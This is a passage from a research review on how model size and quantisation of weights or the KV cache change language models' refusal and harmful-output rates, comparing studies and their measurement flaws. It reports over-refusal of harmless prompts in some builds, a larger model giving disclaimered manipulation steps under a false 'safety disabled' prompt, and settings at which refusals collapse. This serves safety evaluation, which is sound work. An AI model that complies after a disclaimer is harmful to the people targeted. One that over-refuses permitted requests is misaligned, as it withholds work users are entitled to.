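The DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, differ in more than size. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them, from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The largest is the full R1, and the other six are distilled models. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B on Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, the 14B and 32B on general Qwen2.5 models, and the 8B and 70B on Llama. Of the six, only the 70B started from an instruction-tuned model, which had already had safety training.

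### Where larger models are safer

The table below gives harmful-output rates for eight model families. The plain requests are the 70 from Wang and colleagues. StrongReject, which Jiang and colleagues used, is a set of 310 requests that violate developers' usage policies. The adversarial prompts are the 1,768 that Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated in *SSP-Bench*, many with a misleading framing or a false claim of authority. Rates from different prompt sets are not comparable.

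| Family | Prompts | Harmful-output rate by size |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 | Plain | 1.6B: 75.7% and 61.4% (two chat versions); 12B: 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | Plain | 0.6B: 35.7%; 1.7B: 24.3%; 4B: 22.9%; 14B: 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Plain | 0.5B: 12.9%; 3B: 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Plain | 1B: 21.4%; 3B: 27.1% |
| SmolLM | Plain | 135M: 48.6%; 360M: 68.6%; 1.7B: 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | StrongReject | 1.5B: 80.8%; 7B: 63.6%; 8B: 53.4%; 14B: 57.2%; 32B: 49.5%; 70B: 44.7%; 671B: 15.3% |
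| Gemma 3 | Adversarial | 1B: 6.2%; 4B: 8.6%; 12B: 15.6%; 27B: 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (dense) | Adversarial | 4B: 1.4%; 9B: 1.3%; 27B: 0.9% |

Harmful output falls most steeply with size in StableLM-2. The 12B model gave harmful output on 13 of the 70 requests, while the two 1.6B models did so on 53 and 43, three to four times as many. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the comparison includes only one larger model, and the two 1.6B models differ by 14 percentage points.

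Most of the other differences on plain requests are too small to interpret. With 70 prompts and rates near 25%, two models have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Qwen3's fall from 35.7% to 20.0% is just large enough, but the changes between sizes from 1.7B upwards could easily be noise, and so could the rise in Llama 3.2.

The DeepSeek trend covers more sizes, and two pairs of models in it allow a nearly fair comparison because both models in each pair were built from the same type of starting model. Harmful output fell by 17 points from the 1.5B to the 7B mathematics-based model, a clear difference on 310 requests. It fell by 8 points from the 14B to the 32B model, which is borderline significant in an unpaired test. The small rise from 8B to 14B is probably not a real reversal. When Jiang and colleagues sampled five replies to each of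 60 requests, 42% of the 14B model's replies were unsafe, against 52% of the 8B model's.

*Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) looked for a size trend across model families by giving 70 models 509 harmful programming requests and sorting the replies into refusals, harmless information, answers with a warning and plain harmful answers. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.27 with size) and to refuse more often (+0.21). The correlations for answers with a warning (−0.11) and harmless information (−0.01) were close to zero.

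These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.27 means size accounts for about 7% of the variation in harmful answers between models. Some developers do not publish their models' sizes, so the calculation included fewer than 70 models. With 60 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.49 to −0.02. The sample also includes fine-tuned models, such as Dolphin and OpenHermes, whose makers deliberately left refusals out of the training data. If most of those models were small, they could produce such a correlation even if size had no effect.

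### Where they are not

In Gemma 3, harmful output more than doubled between 1B and 12B, then fell slightly at 27B. Deniz and colleagues also read some replies to a separate set of adversarial prompts and found that the larger model often added an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. In one prompt, the user claimed to have disabled all safety limits and asked how to exploit a colleague's guilt. The 1B model refused, but the 27B model opened with "a very strong disclaimer" and then gave step-by-step instructions with sample conversations.

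The 1B model refused 3.7% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with less than 0.5% for each of the three larger models, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything.

The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary prompt set. Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which a panel of other models disagreed, and this selection tends to magnify differences between models. On an existing leaderboard that averages nine older safety tests, the 1B and 27B models scored 93.3% and 92.2%.

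Two oddities in the paper's figures also call for caution. The percentages for each type of harm imply that the four Gemma 3 models answered one set of prompts and the other models a different one. For example, Gemma-3-12B's 19.74% on privacy prompts fits 15 out of 76, while Llama-3.3-70B's 53.66% fits 132 out of 246. This doesn't affect the trend within Gemma 3, but it may make comparisons with other families unreliable. The second oddity is that a table comparing two judges lists Gemma-3-27B as 13.5% safe, while the main results give 85.5%. It would be safer to rerun that model before relying on its figure.

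Like Gemma 3, SmolLM gives more harmful replies to plain requests as model size increases. The count rises from 34 out of 70 at 135M to 50 out of 70 at 1.7B, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. Qwen3.5's rates are flat, but they are near 1%, which leaves little room for a trend to appear.

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversations instead of with single prompts. A simulated user held 900 conversations of up to seven turns with each of seven models, including two sizes each of Llama-2, Phi-3 and Mistral. It found "no apparent trend in safety with varying sizes".

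Refusals were less consistent across model sizes. Jindal and colleagues multiply the share of conversations without harmful output by the share without a refusal, so a model scores well only if it avoids both. Llama-2 scored 44% at 7B and 49% at 13B, and Phi-3 scored 68% at 3.8B and 76% at 14B. The researchers attribute the smaller models' lower scores to more frequent refusals. Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral scored almost the same, at 78% and 77%.

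*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent pattern by model size. It tested whether 17 models endorse risky behaviour that a user describes with enthusiasm, such as eating under 1,000 calories a day. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash did worse than their larger counterparts, but the smaller models from Anthropic and Mistral did as well as the larger ones or better. This is only indirect evidence about small open-weight models, because none of the 17 was open-weight with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

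The HarmBench paper reported in 2024 that size within a family did not predict how well a model resisted attacks. The 33 models it tested ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the finding barely applies to the small sizes at which StableLM-2 and SmolLM show their largest changes.

### Explaining the disagreement

Safety tuning can affect harmfulness more than size does. Jiang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5-32B or its instruction-tuned version. Alibaba's QwQ gave harmful output on 2.9% of the StrongReject requests, compared with 48.6% for Sky-T1 and 49.5% for DeepSeek's model. That gap of more than 45 points at a single size is wider than the 36-point gap between DeepSeek's 1.5B and 70B models. Among small models, a version of MiniCPM-2B with an extra stage of preference training gave harmful output on 45.7% of the plain requests,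 compared with 18.6% for the version without it.

Differences in tuning would explain why model families move in opposite directions, and Jindal and colleagues also attribute their results to developers' priorities. But this explanation could fit any pattern, so it predicts little until someone measures or controls the tuning. Size and tuning may also interact. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Ganguli and colleagues in which 324 people tried to get harmful replies from chat models. This was harder with larger models if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but not if they had other kinds of safety training.

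Small models may also look safe because they misunderstand a request or cannot answer it well. Some of the Gemma 3 results fit this explanation. One prompt asked how a person might word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators would not remove them. The 27B model explained several ways to evade moderation. The 1B model gave general advice on sharing personal experiences, which counted as safe although the model had not refused. The 1B model was also right on only 46% of the factual questions it tried to answer, compared with 86% for the 27B model. But inability does not explain why the 1B model refused some requests it understood, such as the question about the colleague.

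SmolLM's rise on plain requests also fits this explanation, since a 135-million-parameter model struggles to write a competent answer to anything. The results for StableLM-2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 do not fit, because the smallest and presumably least able models gave the most harmful output. The type of prompt may reconcile the two patterns. A small model can follow a plain request but may fail to follow a complicated one, so the same model could appear unsafe on plain requests and safe on adversarial prompts.

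The DeepSeek models give some support for this. Jiang and colleagues also tested them on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The full R1's harmful-output rate rose from 15.3% on StrongReject to 37.2% on the jailbreaks, as one would expect, but the 1.5B model's rate fell from 80.8% to 51.2%. The two sets contain different underlying requests, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

The judge may also treat long and short replies differently. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe replies tended to be longer than safe ones, and their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer. In 22.4% of the DeepSeek models' replies to StrongReject, the reasoning was unsafe but the final answer was safe. If small models reason at greater length or less carefully, that alone could raise their measured harmfulness. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' human labellers also made mistakes with long replies,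 sometimes overlooking a short warning and marking the reply as a plain harmful answer. For Gemma 3, the effect could go either way. A longer reply gives the judge more to object to, but a judge that gives credit for disclaimers would make the larger models look safer.

To test the tuning explanation, an evaluator needs a model family whose developer also published the pretrained models. The evaluator gives the pretrained model of each size the same refusal training and compares the sizes again. If the trend disappears, the developer's tuning probably caused it. The same training data may work less well on some sizes, so the evaluator should adjust the amount of training until over-refusal is about equal across sizes.

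To test for inability, the evaluator pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and difficulty, and measures how often each model completes the harmless version. Dividing the harmful-output rate by this completion rate gives a rough estimate of how often the model was willing to help, if the judge counts only competent replies as harmful. Gemma 3's harmful-output rate is 6.2% at 1B and 14.5% at 27B. If the models complete 45% and 90% of the harmless prompts, the estimates are 13.8% and 16.1%, and most of the gap was due to ability. If the 1B model instead completes 85%, its estimate is 7.3%, and the larger model really is more willing to help.

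To check the judge, an evaluator needs human labels for replies from models of every size, so that the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be calculated separately for each size. The evaluator can also remove disclaimers, reasoning and repeated text from a sample of replies, cut them to a common length and run the judge again. If the harmfulness rates for different sizes move closer together, part of the trend came from the form of the replies. Testing every size on both a plain and an adversarial version of each request would show whether the direction of the trend depends on the prompt, which can't be determined from the DeepSeek results.

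## What quantisation does to refusal and harmful output

Most of the studies described here found that storing a small model's weights at 8 bits has little effect on its refusals, but one found weaker safety even at that precision. At 4 bits, the results range from no measurable change to a drop of more than 40 percentage points in the refusal rate, depending on the model and the rounding method. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how a quantised model will behave.

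### Rounding a group of weights

A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so a quantisation program splits the weights into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and spaces 16 levels evenly across each group's range.

If a group has only six weights, ranging from −0.30 to 0.45, the 15 steps between the lowest and highest levels have to cover 0.75, so each step, called the scale, is 0.05. The program subtracts the minimum (the offset) from each weight, divides by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which is the 4-bit code. When the model runs, the runtime multiplies the code by the scale and adds the offset back.

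| Original weight | (Weight + 0.30) / 0.05 | Stored code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.12 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.08 | 7.6 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.21 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Each error is at most half a step, or 0.025. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, so the errors partly cancel. If every input is 1, the original weights add up to 0.34 and the restored ones to 0.35.

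One unusually large weight makes the grid much coarser. If the largest weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45, the steps would have to cover a range of 3.00, so each would be 0.20. The weights 0.02 and 0.08 would then both be rounded to 0.10. Rounding would change the total from 2.59 to 2.80, an error 21 times as large as before.

Smaller groups limit this damage, because an outlier affects only its own group. But every group needs its own scale and offset, which take up space. With 64 weights per group and 16 bits each for the scale and the offset, the average is

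bits per weight = (64 × 4 + 32) / 64 = 4.5

With the same overhead per group, groups of 32 weights give 5 bits per weight and groups of 128 give 4.25, so two builds labelled "4-bit" can differ in size by almost a fifth.

### How the formats differ

GPTQ and AWQ are widely used methods for making 4-bit models that run on graphics cards. Both modify plain rounding to reduce its effect on the model's calculations.

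GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far. Suppose the second and fourth weights in the table always receive the same input. Plain rounding raises both by 0.02, for a combined error of 0.04. GPTQ would round the second weight up by 0.02 and then lower the fourth from 0.08 to 0.06. The fourth would then round to 0.05, for a combined error of −0.01.

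AWQ protects the weights that receive large inputs, because rounding errors in those weights have the greatest effect. It multiplies each of these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the input by the same factor. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.08 would normally round to 0.10, an error of +0.02. If the weight is first doubled to 0.16, it rounds to 0.15. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.075, so the error is only −0.005.

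Both methods run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to record which inputs the weights receive. The choice of text can greatly change the resulting build. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, made two 4-bit GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B. The build calibrated on 128 general text samples answered 53% of four-option medical exam questions correctly, the same as the original model. The build calibrated on 128 practice questions for the same exam got 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

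GGUF files for llama.cpp come in quantisation levels such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the first digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. Many levels mix precisions. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), Q4_K_M stores some attention weights at 6 bits and less critical weights at 4. It averages about 4.85 bits per weight, compared with 3.5 for Q3_K_S and 2.5 for Q2_K.

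Key-value-cache quantisation lowers the precision of a model's cache and leaves its weights unchanged. While generating text, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This cache grows with the length of the conversation, and some runtimes can store each number in it at 8 bits or fewer. Because this is a runtime setting, the model file and its hash stay the same, and an evaluator who records only the file will miss it.

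### Evidence on quantised weights

Prasad and Pal's results are the most reassuring. In seven of the nine instruction-tuned models they tested, the 4-bit build gave harmful output no more often than the original did. The models came from six families, and each was tested at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

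The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose harmful-output rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It also had the weakest safety behaviour before quantisation. Perhaps it was already close to complying with many of the requests it refused, although one model isn't enough to establish that. The study also used a different quantisation method for each precision, so a difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit builds could come from the method as well as the number of bits.

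Temperature was the larger risk in these tests. At a temperature of 1, the measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53.0%. Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantisation and high temperature make each other worse. Their interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Adding the separate effects therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of the combined effect for models like these.

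In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found more damage, and the amount depended on the combination of quantisation method and model. They put 1,067 difficult safety questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Besides AWQ, they used QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, and AQLM and QuIP#, which store several weights together as entries in a table of common patterns. A larger Gemma model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The figures below are the percentages of replies it judged safe.

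| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so the ranking of methods for one model did not hold for the other. For Llama, 2-bit AQLM was also safer than 4-bit QuIP#. A later version of the study extends the comparison to 66 quantised variants of four models and, according to Twagirayezu and Mitra, concludes that no method consistently outperformed the rest.

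Twagirayezu and Mitra tested how often five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters refused 450 harmful medical requests when quantised with GPTQ to 8 and 4 bits. The largest change in percentage points was in Qwen2.5-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits. This fall is only just statistically significant in an unpaired test. They describe it as a 17.8% loss, meaning a share of the original model's refusals, which is easy to misread as 17.8 percentage points. Meditron-7B had the largest relative loss, 28.3%, but its refusal rate fell only from 10.2% to 7.3%, a difference of about 13 requests.

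Refusal rates differed far more between models than between builds of the same model. At 16 bits, they ranged from 10.2% in Meditron to 74.9% in the most cautious model. Part of that range is unsurprising because Meditron and BioMistral had no instruction tuning, but even the three instruction-tuned models ranged from 37% to 75%. The choice of model will therefore usually affect refusal more than the choice between 16 and 4 bits, though this doesn't make a 7-point fall in the chosen model acceptable.

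According to Twagirayezu and Mitra's summary, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every type of quantisation method tested at 4 and 8 bits weakened safety, and that methods that train the model during quantisation weakened it most. Such training is a form of fine-tuning, so the results for those methods don't isolate the effect of rounding. *Q-resafe* also measured some conditions with 49 replies per request under different sampling settings, and the resulting harmful-output rates may not be comparable with rates from a single reply.

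Researchers have worried about safety after compression since at least 2024. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) cites *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) among earlier studies in which trust-related behaviour changed although general usefulness held up. He also cites 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues on models deliberately built to become harmful when quantised. If a model comes from an unknown uploader, a clean result at 16 bits is therefore weak evidence that the 4-bit copy is safe.

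### Kadadekar's missing refusals

Kadadekar's own study has the most striking results. It tested six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, using six baselines and 45 quantised builds in AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF (down to Q2_K). In nine of the quantised builds, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a score for text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Seven of those nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds, although the study included only 11 builds in those two formats.

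A team that checked only text quality would probably have approved these nine builds. But the size of the drops depends heavily on how Kadadekar counted refusals. The headline figures come from a program that searches for about 15 refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which gives the results behind the paper and has had no peer review, says that the program misses contractions such as "I can't". The project also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the replies:

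| Build | Change in refusal by phrase search (points) | Change by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | −56.8 | −2.3 |

In the last row, the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B lost more than half of its refusals by phrase search, but the judge found that it still refused 97.7% of the requests, presumably in words that weren't on the phrase list. The rows for Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B are two of Kadadekar's nine cases, although by the judge's count both fall well short of the 10-point drop that his definition requires. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two Llama models and the GPTQ build of Phi-2 show large drops by both measures.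 The paper's summary gives even larger maximum changes by the judge's count, 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, but doesn't name the models.

The two automatic methods also disagree outside these eight builds. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, measures agreement between its automated classifiers and language-model judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench. These values probably exaggerate the disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when almost every reply gets the same label. But the phrase search is clearly not measuring refusal, since it puts Mistral 7B's refusal rate at 24% and the judge puts it at 91%.

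Even where the judge found fewer refusals, the models did not necessarily give more harmful answers. The judge had only two labels, refusal and compliance, so it may have counted gibberish as compliance.

Llama-3.2-1B's text-quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ. Quantisation removes most of the detail in a model's weights, so a real improvement is unlikely. Banterhearts' report 125 attributes the gain to degenerate output that is more repetitive but superficially scores well. Report 134 attributes it to fluent harmful answers replacing short refusals, but the quality scores came from ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The degenerate-text explanation is more plausible, and if it is right, some of the refusals that disappeared under quantisation in this model were probably replaced by broken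 text too.

This explanation is weaker for Phi-2. The GPTQ build answered 71% of the questions in a science test correctly, the best result of any AWQ or GPTQ build in the study, so it had kept much of its ability. The replies behind its fall in judged refusal, from 70.0% to 41.9%, are therefore more likely to include usable harmful answers. Both judges in the study were language models, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies to find out.

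The runtime could also account for some of the difference, as Banterhearts acknowledges. The GGUF builds and the 16-bit baselines ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A 16-bit run of the refusal tests in Transformers would have shown how much of the difference came from the runtime.

Refusal changed less in GGUF builds at moderate precision. At Q4_K_M, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points across the six models, and that largest change was an increase in Phi-2. The phrase search showed a 10-point fall for Llama-3.2-3B at the same level, but the judge scored both the original and the Q4_K_M build as refusing every request. The Q4_K_M result is probably the most useful of these for people who run models on a laptop, but six models are a small sample. Even if two in five models lost many refusals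 at this level, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### Quantising the cache

Cache quantisation can remove refusals even when every weight stays at 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models, seven of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets and greedy decoding. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It differs from the change in refusal rate because it ignores prompts that switch from compliance to refusal, and random changes alone can push it above zero. This noise seems small here, since the measure was only 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B with an evenly rounded 8-bit cache.

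The small models broke down at very different points on AdvBench:

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% |

Refusals can drop abruptly as the cache is quantised further. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and nearly all of them with a 2-bit cache. Finding no effect at one setting therefore doesn't show that the next setting down is almost as safe.

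Some of these losses happened in models that had stopped working properly. Qwen2.5-7B's score for following precise instructions had already fallen from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits, so many of its "compliant" replies at 4 bits may have been useless. The loss in Mistral-7B at 4 bits is more worrying, because the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before quantisation.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to outliers like the one in the worked example. A few positions in the keys and values have a much wider range than the rest. If the numbers that refusal depends on share a scale with such an outlier, the grid is too coarse for them, and rounding erases their differences. Giving each group of 64 positions its own scale cut Gemma's losses at 2 bits from about 92% to 2.7% and used roughly 3% more memory. This is good evidence that the coarse grid was responsible, because the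 repair changed only the scales and kept the 2-bit codes.

The same repair barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals at 4 bits. Keeping the cache for its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9%. Refusals are therefore vulnerable in different places in different models, and a fix for one model may do nothing for another.

These were mostly simulations, but Xu and colleagues also tested vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. It offers two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one and 7.1% with the other, compared with 0.2% with even rounding. The two formats split their 8 bits differently between range and precision, so "8-bit cache" is too vague for a test report.

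### Text quality is no substitute for a safety test

Developers of quantisation methods usually report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is a poor measure of refusal because it averages over every token, and refusals depend on very few of them. A text of 10,000 tokens might contain ten at which the model begins either to refuse or to comply. If quantisation cuts the probability of the refusing token from 90% to 10% at all ten, perplexity rises by only about 0.2%. The usual test texts are ordinary prose and may contain no refusals.

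Changes in perplexity can understate or overstate the effect of quantisation on refusal. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model lost 15.2% of its refusals. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. An evaluator relying on perplexity would have approved the first model and rejected the second, even though the first lost far more of its refusals.

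Accuracy tests are no better as a guide to safety. Of the five models in the clinical study, Qwen2.5-7B was among the best at retaining medical knowledge at 4 bits, but its refusal rate fell by the most percentage points. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety scores. In every pair, higher quality was associated with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. Each correlation is based on only a few builds, so the individual values are rough, but they offer no basis for a general rule linking quality to safety.

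Kadadekar proposes a screen based on the wording of refusals. Builds that lost many refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrase and to begin each refusal differently. A score combining four such features flagged all nine cases, plus a tenth, borderline one, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised builds. But he chose the features and cut-offs using these same builds, so the screen may do worse on new ones. The screen saves the work of judging replies to harmful prompts, but the model must still generate them.

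### The conclusion depends on the harm measured

Kharinaev and colleagues also used SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about what is safe or ethical. The original Llama 3.1 8B and a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse both scored 73.9% on average. But human reviewers judged 7.4% of the original's free-text replies unsafe, compared with 37.0% of the modified version's. SafetyBench measures whether a model can identify the safe answer, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing from the score about whether the model will refuse.

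Human labels also separate harmful replies from broken ones. For the 2-bit QuIP# build of the same Llama model, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies accounted for about 6 points of that fall, and gibberish or repetition for nearly all the rest. An evaluator who reported only the fall in safe replies would have made the increase in harmful replies look about twice as large as it was.

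Over-refusal can rise at the same time as harmful compliance. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts that it had previously refused. The model had largely lost the ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. Testing it on only safe or only unsafe prompts would have missed this and made it look too cautious or too permissive, respectively.

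Other harms don't involve refusal. Banterhearts tested social bias with 198 questions per build and found that resistance to stereotyped answers fell by 6 to 21 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds. Only three of those falls exceeded 13.9 points, the smallest change the test could reliably detect. Banterhearts found no clear effect on truthfulness, but this is uninformative because that test had 50 questions and could detect only changes of about 28 points. The clinical study found a 27% relative drop in the quality of Qwen2.5-7B's advice on medical emergencies at 4 bits, but it used only 19 cases and the model graded its own answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra rightly treat this result as a reason to run a larger test.

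### The studies side by side

In the table, "points" means percentage points. In the cache study, the weights stay at 16 bits. The conflict between the two sets of AWQ results is the hardest to explain. Kaya investigates such disagreements by comparing quantisation with matched perturbations of the weights.

| Study | Models | Formats | Direction | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Pal | 9, from six families | GPTQ 8-bit, AWQ 4-bit | Harmful output the same or lower in 7 of 9 at 4 bits | SmolLM3-3B up from 18.5% to 36.0% |
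| Kharinaev and colleagues, earlier version | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP#, AQLM at 4 or 2 bits | Mostly less safe; best 4-bit method differs by model | Safe replies from +0.2 to −8.6 points at 4 bits, and down 4.0 to 14.7 at 2 bits |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | 5, of 7–8B | GPTQ 8-bit, 4-bit | Little change at 8 bits; mixed at 4 bits | Largest fall in refusal almost 7 points; originals range from 10.2% to 74.9% |
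| *Q-resafe* | Includes Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B | Several methods at 4 and 8 bits, some with training | Less safe | Greatest with methods that train the model |
| Kadadekar, GGUF | 6, of 1.2–7.6B | Q8_0 to Q2_K | Little change down to Q4_K_M; mixed below | Judged refusal within 2.7 points at Q4_K_M |
| Kadadekar, AWQ and GPTQ | The same 6 (Phi-2 with GPTQ only) | 4-bit | Refusal lower in all 11 builds by phrase search | Down 12 to 68 points by phrase search; 16 to 44 by judge in the four smaller models |
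| Xu and colleagues | 11, of 3.8–72B | Cache at 8 to 2 bits | Sudden loss of refusals at a point that differs by model | 15.2% of refusals lost in Mistral-7B and 90.3% in Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits |

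## Why quantisation studies disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya each made 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ, but their results conflict. Kadadekar reports that the refusal rate fell by 23 percentage points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. Kaya found no clear shift in compliance under AWQ (+1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +4.8) and a 5.2-point drop under GPTQ. An evaluator would reject both builds based on Kadadekar's results, whereas the GPTQ build looks slightly more cautious than the original in Kaya's.

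### One method name, many builds

The two studies have little in common beyond the model and the names of the methods:

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Probably 220, plain AdvBench requests and jailbreaks | 400 jailbreaks |
| Outcome | Refusal | Fulfilment of the request |
| Judge | Phrase search, checked with Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Quantisation tool | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm, for Apple computers |
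| Weights per group | 128 | 64 |
| Calibration text | No safety-related prompts | 128 passages of the tool's default text |
| Runtime | Ollama for the original, Transformers for the 4-bit builds | The same for both |

The group size in the first column comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which covers the same builds. The figure of 220 is an inference. Each build answered 468 safety prompts, and 220 remain after subtracting the 198 that measured bias and the 50 that measured truthfulness. Every listed fall in refusal also corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 220.

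A faulty judge probably does not explain the conflict. For these two builds, the phrase search and Gemma showed almost the same fall in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 replies from across the study, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them. The relabelling did not clear any of the builds that Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous. But no person read the replies, so some of those that stopped counting as refusals may be gibberish.

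The change of runtime probably can't account for 20 points either. When Kaya ran two of the originals in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp, the rates differed by at most 2.5 points, which was not significant. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that in two decision-making models, changing the runtime generally flipped fewer decisions than 8-bit quantisation did. A different chat template could have a larger effect, which Kaya's comparison would not have shown because both programs received the same tokens.

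Finally, the builds themselves differ. Each combination of tool, group size and calibration text rounds the weights differently, as Twagirayezu and Mitra's two GPTQ builds of one model showed. A method can even work on one model and fail on another with the same tool and options. mlx-lm's GPTQ produced a sound Llama-3.2-3B but a broken Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya excluded the Qwen build, which on average gave each token of a reference text about 1/11,000 of the probability the original model gave it.

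A method's name and its number of bits per weight don't identify a build either. For Qwen2.5-3B, an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 and a llama.cpp Q4_K_M build both averaged 5.00 bits per weight. In one of Kaya's tests, harmful output rose by 4.1 points in the mlx-lm build but did not change significantly in the llama.cpp build (−1.2 points).

### Measurement error that changes with precision

Some disagreement comes from judges whose error rates differ between the original and quantised versions of a model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, estimated the size of this effect in eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model the 520 AdvBench instructions at 16 bits and in two quantised formats from the bitsandbytes library, 8-bit LLM.int8() and 4-bit NF4.

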